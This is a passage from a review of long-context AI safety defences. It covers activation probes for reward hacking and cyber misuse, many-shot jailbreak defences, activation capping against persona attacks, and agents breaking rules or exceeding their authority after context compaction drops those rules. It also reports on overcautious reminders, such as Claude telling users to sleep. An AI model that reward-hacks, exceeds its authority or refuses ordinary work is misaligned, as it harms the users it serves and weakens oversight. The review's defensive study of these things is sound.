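Kramár and colleagues had nearly 2,000 short attacks to train on, but for some kinds of harm a developer may have only a handful. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes for spam and dishonesty on few positives, which are examples of the behaviour the probe should detect. With one to ten positives, training with many negatives worked better on average than training with an equal number. Adding positives written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, although adding too many made the probe worse. Probes on larger models needed fewer positives.

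This suits long-context safety well, because harmless long texts are plentiful and harmful ones are scarce. But detecting spam or dishonesty does not require a probe to distinguish an attack on a computer network from a legitimate security test, and Tyagi and Heimersheim did not study the effect of length.

Testing such a probe takes more unsafe examples than training it. If a probe catches all ten unsafe examples in a test, its true recall on unsafe examples could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that recall is at least 95%, the probe must catch all the unsafe examples in a test of at least 59, and the developer can't reuse training examples. If recall might vary with length, the developer needs a separate test set for each length.

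Synthetic examples can sometimes replace real ones entirely. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used synthetic data to train probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations to recognise conversations that might lead to significant harm. The probes worked well on varied real data. They performed about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task, and needed about a million times less computation. The paper also introduced the maximum of rolling means to probing, in a version without attention weights.

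Another way to reduce the need for labels is to give the model a prompt about the monitoring task before reading its activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025) recommend this in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, partly because it generalises well, but it requires extra computation every time the monitor runs. On a long input, that could use up much of the computation that probes save.

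Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the intended task. The researchers found a signal for it by comparing the average activations in two sets of simple, synthetic code examples. The paper reports that the probes generalise well beyond this training data and catch cases that language models miss when they read the agent's reasoning. Agent transcripts can be very long, so the result is encouraging for developers who have only short examples, but it does not show how well such probes catch other kinds of misbehaviour.

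### A probe trained on long agent transcripts

Reflection trained directly on long material, which is more expensive. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Beam trained on 52,387 conversations between users and agents. Half are longer than 18,600 tokens, and the longest has about 221,000. The conversations come from simulated attacks, outside suppliers and real use.

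The training set has 2.1 billion tokens. Reading it once would take people about 111,000 hours and cost around $940,000 at the earlier rate of $8.50 an hour. Running it once through Beam, which uses about 23 billion parameters for each token, would cost about $200 at the computing rates assumed earlier, excluding attention. The researchers avoided the cost of human readers by having language models split the transcripts into chunks and label more than a million of them as harmful or harmless.

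The probe has about 350,000 parameters and a small memory of 128 numbers that it updates at every token, so its score can depend on earlier parts of the conversation without reprocessing them. The next table compares it with two probes that lack this memory and with Kimi K3, a large language model that received each chunk with the text before it. The researchers set all thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts in the validation data.

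| Monitor | Harmful chunks detected | Harmful transcripts detected | Harmless transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with memory | 93.1% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Attention weighting | 88.4% | 93.0% | 6.0% |
| Probe scoring each token separately | 83.3% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 92.6% | 5.9% |

All four detected about the same share of harmful transcripts. Memory mainly helped the probe find where in a transcript the harm occurred, which matters if the application has to stop an agent before its next action.

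In a separate comparison, Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical probes with either a label for every chunk or one label for the whole transcript. The probes trained on whole-transcript labels were slightly better at detecting whether a transcript contained any harm, but much worse at locating it. A developer who only wants to select transcripts for review could therefore skip labelling where the harm occurs, which people find especially hard to agree on.

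The probe kept improving with more data up to about a million chunks, with no clear sign of levelling off. Tyagi and Heimersheim succeeded with only a handful of positive examples, but the tasks differ in difficulty. A few examples may be enough for a probe to find a strong signal such as spam, but it has to learn many details to distinguish attacking a computer system from defending one.

Evidence at the greatest lengths is still limited. All the monitors became less accurate as more text came before a chunk, but only 29 of the transcripts used to measure this reached 128,000 preceding tokens. Long and short transcripts also differed in content, so length may not be the only cause. False alarms are easier to measure. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, which were up to 1.02 million tokens long.

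The probe again did better on synthetic tests than on real use. With thresholds set to flag at most 1% of harmless validation transcripts, it detected 92.1% of harmful transcripts from simulated attacks but 72.7% of those from real use. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers left out chunks that their labelling system could not classify with confidence, and those probably include many of the hardest cases.

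Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The share of all attack attempts that succeeded without triggering an alert fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacking system had never received feedback from the probe, so it could not have learned to avoid detection. Even so, at least one attack went undetected for 16 of the 88 harmful goals.

Running the probe on the same four processors as Beam reduced the number of tokens generated per second by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users and increased the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor reduced the loss of speed to 0.6%.

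## Instructions, reminders and shortened contexts

Guards and probes detect harm, but the application then has to respond, usually by blocking the answer. Other defences are meant to make the answer itself safer without training the model. Some change the model's input, as Ackerman and Panickssery did when they removed role markers from user text. Others adjust the model's activations while it runs.

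### Safety prompts

The simplest defence is an extra instruction. Lu, Cheng and colleagues compared models' safety with and without a long text, and also tried two existing safety prompts on four of those models. Self-reminder asks the model to answer responsibly. Goal prioritization, which is stronger, tells it to put safety ahead of helpfulness.

The table shows how often each model was safe in both orderings of request and text. The last column estimates the score each model would get if the long text had no effect, calculated by squaring its score on the request alone with goal prioritization.

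| Model | No safety prompt | Self-reminder | Goal prioritization | Expected if the text had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.4% | 87.4% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.1% | 76.3% | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 60.2% | 84.4% | 92.5% |

These are very large gains for a defence that needs no training data. Lu, Cheng and colleagues stress that a significant gap between long and short inputs remains, and suggest fine-tuning on long safety data to close it. But they again require two safe answers for long inputs and only one for short inputs. After adjusting for this, the gap disappears for GPT-4o and shrinks to 4 to 12 points for the other models.

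The experiment does not measure over-refusal, because it includes no harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score 100% on this benchmark. A fraud investigator who wants a summary of a report on scams might also get a refusal. The texts are fairly short too, so the results do not show whether one instruction still works across several hundred thousand tokens.

Chen and colleagues got much weaker results from a defence they also call goal prioritization, which reduced the success rate of many-shot jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B only from 63.5% to 52.0%. The two studies may have tested different methods, because Chen's version has the model write and rank five answers, which adds about 7.5 seconds.

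### One safe demonstration

Chen and colleagues' own defence adds an example instead of an instruction. After the user's request, the application inserts an exchange in which someone asks how to get around security checks and the assistant briefly refuses. The exchange is the same for every model and request.

The idea comes from the drift they saw in how a model represents a harmful request as bad examples accumulate. They compare this drift to fine-tuning, with each example acting like a small training step. The total shift in the representation of request x is then approximately

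Δz(x) ≈ Δz_harm(x) + Δz_safe(x)

where the first term comes from the bad examples and the second from the safe one. They argue that a single refusal can outweigh many bad examples because safety training has taught the model to treat very different harmful requests in much the same way, which makes the push towards refusal strong and concentrated.

This explanation does not fit the defence well. Because the model attends only to earlier text, an exchange placed after the request cannot change how the model represents the request, only what it computes afterwards as it begins to answer. An exchange placed before the request could change that representation, but earlier placements worked far worse. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded 58.0% of the time with the safe exchange at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. A simpler explanation is that the model gives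 extra weight to the most recent example.

The measured effect is large whatever the explanation:

| Model | Many-shot success, no defence | With one safe demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

Success rates also stayed low as the number of bad examples rose from 32 to 256. The demonstration added about 0.05 seconds per request and barely affected ordinary use. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. No model's score fell by a full point on either of two long-document tests.

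The success rate of two multi-turn attacks fell to 0.0% for all four models on both sets of harmful requests. This result deserves scrutiny because a model that answered the inserted question instead of the user's would also count as safe, and an automatic classifier did the scoring. Chen and colleagues recommend more human evaluation and tests against attackers who adapt to the defence.

The prompts were also short. Where Chen and colleagues report lengths, the averages range from about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens, although some of the models accept a million.

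### Reminders and model switching in long chats

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions. Engadget's *ChatGPT will now remind you to take breaks, following mental health concerns* describes them as pop-ups that users have to click through to continue. They are aimed at the user and don't change the model's context, so they can help only by interrupting or shortening the conversation. According to the news report *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the idea came from research on heavy users. Some people at the company thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the company did not act on the suggestion until months later, when reports emerged of severe effects on some users.

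OpenAI also began switching models mid-conversation. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted an explanation from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. When a conversation touches on sensitive or emotional topics, the system may pass a message to a reasoning model or to GPT-5, which OpenAI designed to handle such topics with extra care. It routes each message separately, and the switch is temporary.

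Many users objected. The Decoder noted that people find out about a switch only if they ask the model. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* reported that even paying subscribers could not turn the system off. One subscriber complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers".

As with guards and probes, rare cases make false alarms hard to avoid. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a router catches 99% of those messages and wrongly switches 1% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it would correctly switch 495 and wrongly switch about 10,000, so about 95% of its switches would be wrong. The real system covers more topics, which should make a larger share of its switches correct.

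OpenAI estimates that an improved model and additional safeguards together reduced undesired responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%. It has not separated the benefit of switching from that of the other changes.

Anthropic guides Claude in sensitive conversations through both training and a system prompt, but in a long chat the system prompt is far from the latest message. Noqta (2026), a technology site, describes a "Long Conversation Reminder" that repeats instructions about wellbeing once a chat passes a certain number of tokens. The reminder would place these instructions closer to the start of Claude's answer, where Chen and colleagues' demonstration worked best.

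The reminder has also drawn complaints. UX Magazine's *The Long Conversation Problem* objects that the reminder tells Claude to look for flaws in users' ideas and for symptoms of mental illness, and that users could read these instructions in Claude's displayed reasoning. In 2026, people reported that Claude was telling them to go to bed at times such as 8:30 in the morning. Noqta blames the reminder and the system prompt. Gadget Review's *Anthropic Explains Why AI Bot Claude Tells Users To Go To Sleep* reports that an Anthropic employee admitted the advice often misfires, and that the company attributes the advice to overzealous safety training. If training is the main cause, removing the reminder would not fix the problem.

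A reminder triggered by length alone reaches everyone who has a long conversation, including people editing a novel or debugging a program. Each mistaken reminder does less harm than a wrongly blocked answer, because the model can decide that the reminder does not apply. But outsiders have difficulty weighing the benefits of reminders against these mistakes. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, which is used in some chats with web search turned off, while other chats use unpublished versions.

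### Removing text from the context

Shortening the context reduces the amount of harmless text that can dilute a harmful passage. It can also remove the bad examples or emotional exchanges that pull a model away from its usual behaviour, but it can remove information that the model needs to behave safely too.

A filter drops selected passages before the model reads them. Lu, Cheng and colleagues suggest filtering out content on harmful topics and condensing long texts to their main points, though they tested neither. Based on their experiment on length, condensing should help the Llama models, whose safety declined steadily as texts got longer, but might not help the GPT-4o models, which were already much less safe with the 500 most relevant words. Filtering out harmful topics could help, but it would also remove material the fraud investigator needs.

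Starting a new conversation removes all earlier messages from the model's context, including any bad examples. Anthropic allows Claude to end a conversation in extreme cases, after which the user can open a new chat or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Starting over also removes warning signs. OpenAI gives the example of someone who expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another, and says it is researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately in the second.

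An agent in the middle of a task can't simply start again, so it replaces its history with a summary or a selection from it, which developers call compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that agents compact their history when it outgrows the context window, and often earlier because models get worse as their input grows. From then on, the model sees only the compacted version. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes a summary as a prediction of what the rest of the session will need, and adds that rewording the history can change how cautious the agent is.

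### Rules that disappear from summaries

Shiyang Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured what happens when that prediction is wrong. Each test session begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then does harmless work until its history is compacted, and finally receives a request that would break the rule. A program checks whether the agent's last action has the forbidden effect. These are the results for seven models on nine rules, with three attempts at each:

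| What the agent has in its context | Sessions in which it breaks the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule at any point | 47% |
| The rule and the full history | 0% |
| A summary of the history | 30% |
| A summary, with the rule added back word for word | 0% |

Results for summaries ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In a check of 81 compacted sessions, agents broke the rule in 40% of the 63 sessions where compaction had removed it and in none of the 18 where it remained.

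GLM-5.1 broke the rule because the summary omitted it, not because the context was long. It obeyed the rule throughout an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of sessions when its summary left the rule out, and in none when the researcher put the rule back into the same summary. The model that wrote the summary affected how often agents broke rules more than the model that acted on it. With summaries by GLM-5.1, agents broke company rules in 7% to 13% of sessions. With summaries by DeepSeek, they did so in 33% to 93%, including 53% for GLM-5.1.

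Violations of company-specific rules rose most, from 0% to 50%. For actions that models often refuse without being told, such as deleting a production database or disclosing a customer's social security number, violations rose by only 6 percentage points. A summary can remove a company's spending limit, which may exist only in the context, but it cannot remove safety training, which is stored in the model's weights. Rules in the system message were also protected, because the software kept that message intact.

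The test deliberately used short summaries. At a 300-word limit, 88% of summaries kept the rule, compared with 23% at a 15-word limit. But losses also built up with repeated compaction, and after four rounds agents broke the rule in 78% of sessions.

Real sessions show a similar pattern. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 sessions between users and agents, using a language model to extract 269 instructions given before a compaction. About 81% of the instructions survived. Only 6.2% of descriptions of the features users wanted were lost, compared with 35.9% of instructions on how to work and 36.8% of instructions on what to leave alone. According to the paper, this is because an agent can often tell what it was building from its unfinished work, but the work contains no trace of what the user told it not to touch. Most safety instructions are also about what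 an agent should leave alone.

Losing such an instruction can have serious consequences. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) gave agents legitimate tasks that offered a chance to exceed their authority. The agents never did so when they had the full context, or a compacted one that kept the limits on their authority. When the compacted context left those limits out, the agents exceeded their authority 87% of the time. The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary summaries lose them.

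Adding the rule back after every compaction, which *Governance Decay* calls constraint pinning, takes about 47 tokens. Pinning does not seem to make agents too cautious. They completed 99% of 84 permitted actions with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when the rule was part of the full history.

Pinning works only for rules that someone can identify and quote in advance. The court order in Maria's folder is in one document among many, and it becomes important only when the user asks for a friendly note. A developer would not have known to pin it, the later ruling that lifts it, or an early remark about a neighbour's working hours. Storing the original history and searching it before risky actions might help, but the agent would first have to recognise that an action was risky.

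### Limiting drift inside the model

A developer who controls the model can correct the activations that the context produces, without changing the context itself. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed a way to do this in *The Assistant Axis*, which came partly from a research programme run by Anthropic. They asked three open-weight models to answer questions both as themselves and in up to 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from those for the normal assistant to get a direction, v, which they call the assistant axis. The dot product of v with the model's current activations, h, indicates how close the model is to its usual character.

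The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near their usual position when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of whether AI is conscious. In a separate test, models that had drifted further were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52.

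The user's latest message predicted the model's position well, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation. Drift may therefore depend more on what the user has just written than on the length of the conversation, although the earlier conversation also shapes that message.

Activation capping stops the model from moving too far. At each selected layer and token, it applies

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

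Here v has length one and τ is the lowest permitted value of h · v. If τ is 5 and the current value is 2, the formula adds 3v and raises the value to 5. If the value is already 7, nothing changes. The researchers used the values in 912,000 responses to set τ close to the average for the normal assistant. They capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that ask a model to adopt a harmful persona. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But without capping, the prompts had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed after a reduction of that size.

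The researchers also replayed a few troubling conversations with capping, keeping the user messages the same. In one, Llama had originally encouraged a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping it recognised the messages as signs of serious distress. In another, Qwen stopped reinforcing a user's delusion about having discovered a new kind of mind. These cases are encouraging but few, and because the user messages were fixed, they cannot show how a person would have reacted to the better answers.

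Capping could also make legitimate fiction or role-play flatter, because requests to write in a particular author's voice moved the models away from their usual character too. None of the four ability tests measures this. The researchers did not test frontier models or models trained to reason at length. Like attention-head sharpening in guard models, capping requires access to a model's internals, so a customer who uses a model through an online service can't add it.

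### What the four approaches need

None of these defences requires long harmful examples to build. Safety prompts and reminders need only a few sentences, the demonstration needs one short exchange, and pinning needs only the rule. Capping needs many responses, but the model generates them and another model sorts them. The defences differ more in how reliable they are and how far researchers have tested them than in the data they need.

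| Approach | Running cost | Evidence on reliability | Length tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added text | One instruction or exchange per request | Large gains; over-refusal unmeasured for the safety prompts | Mostly under 10,000 tokens |
| Reminders and switching | A short text, or a different model for some messages | Complaints about misjudgement; no separate measure of benefit | Real long chats, without published results by length |
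| Compaction with pinned rules | One summary per compaction and about 47 tokens | No violations in the main test, for rules known in advance | A few thousand tokens |
| Activation capping | Under 0.001% more arithmetic for Llama 3.3 70B | Nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to persona prompts | Up to 15 turns |

The evidence therefore covers only contexts far shorter than a million tokens. A developer could extend it cheaply for pinned rules. A program can generate harmless work of any length, place a rule at the start and check the agent's final action, so nobody has to read the session. If an agent breaks no rules in 300 such sessions, the developer can be 95% confident that its true violation rate is below about 1%. If each session is 200,000 tokens long, the total is 60 million tokens, which would cost about $600 to process once at the $10 per million assumed earlier.

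Reminders and capping are harder to test because they are meant for conversations where no fixed rule separates a good reply from a bad one. Testing them at full length would require conversations like the million-word one that Adler analysed, and people qualified to judge the replies.
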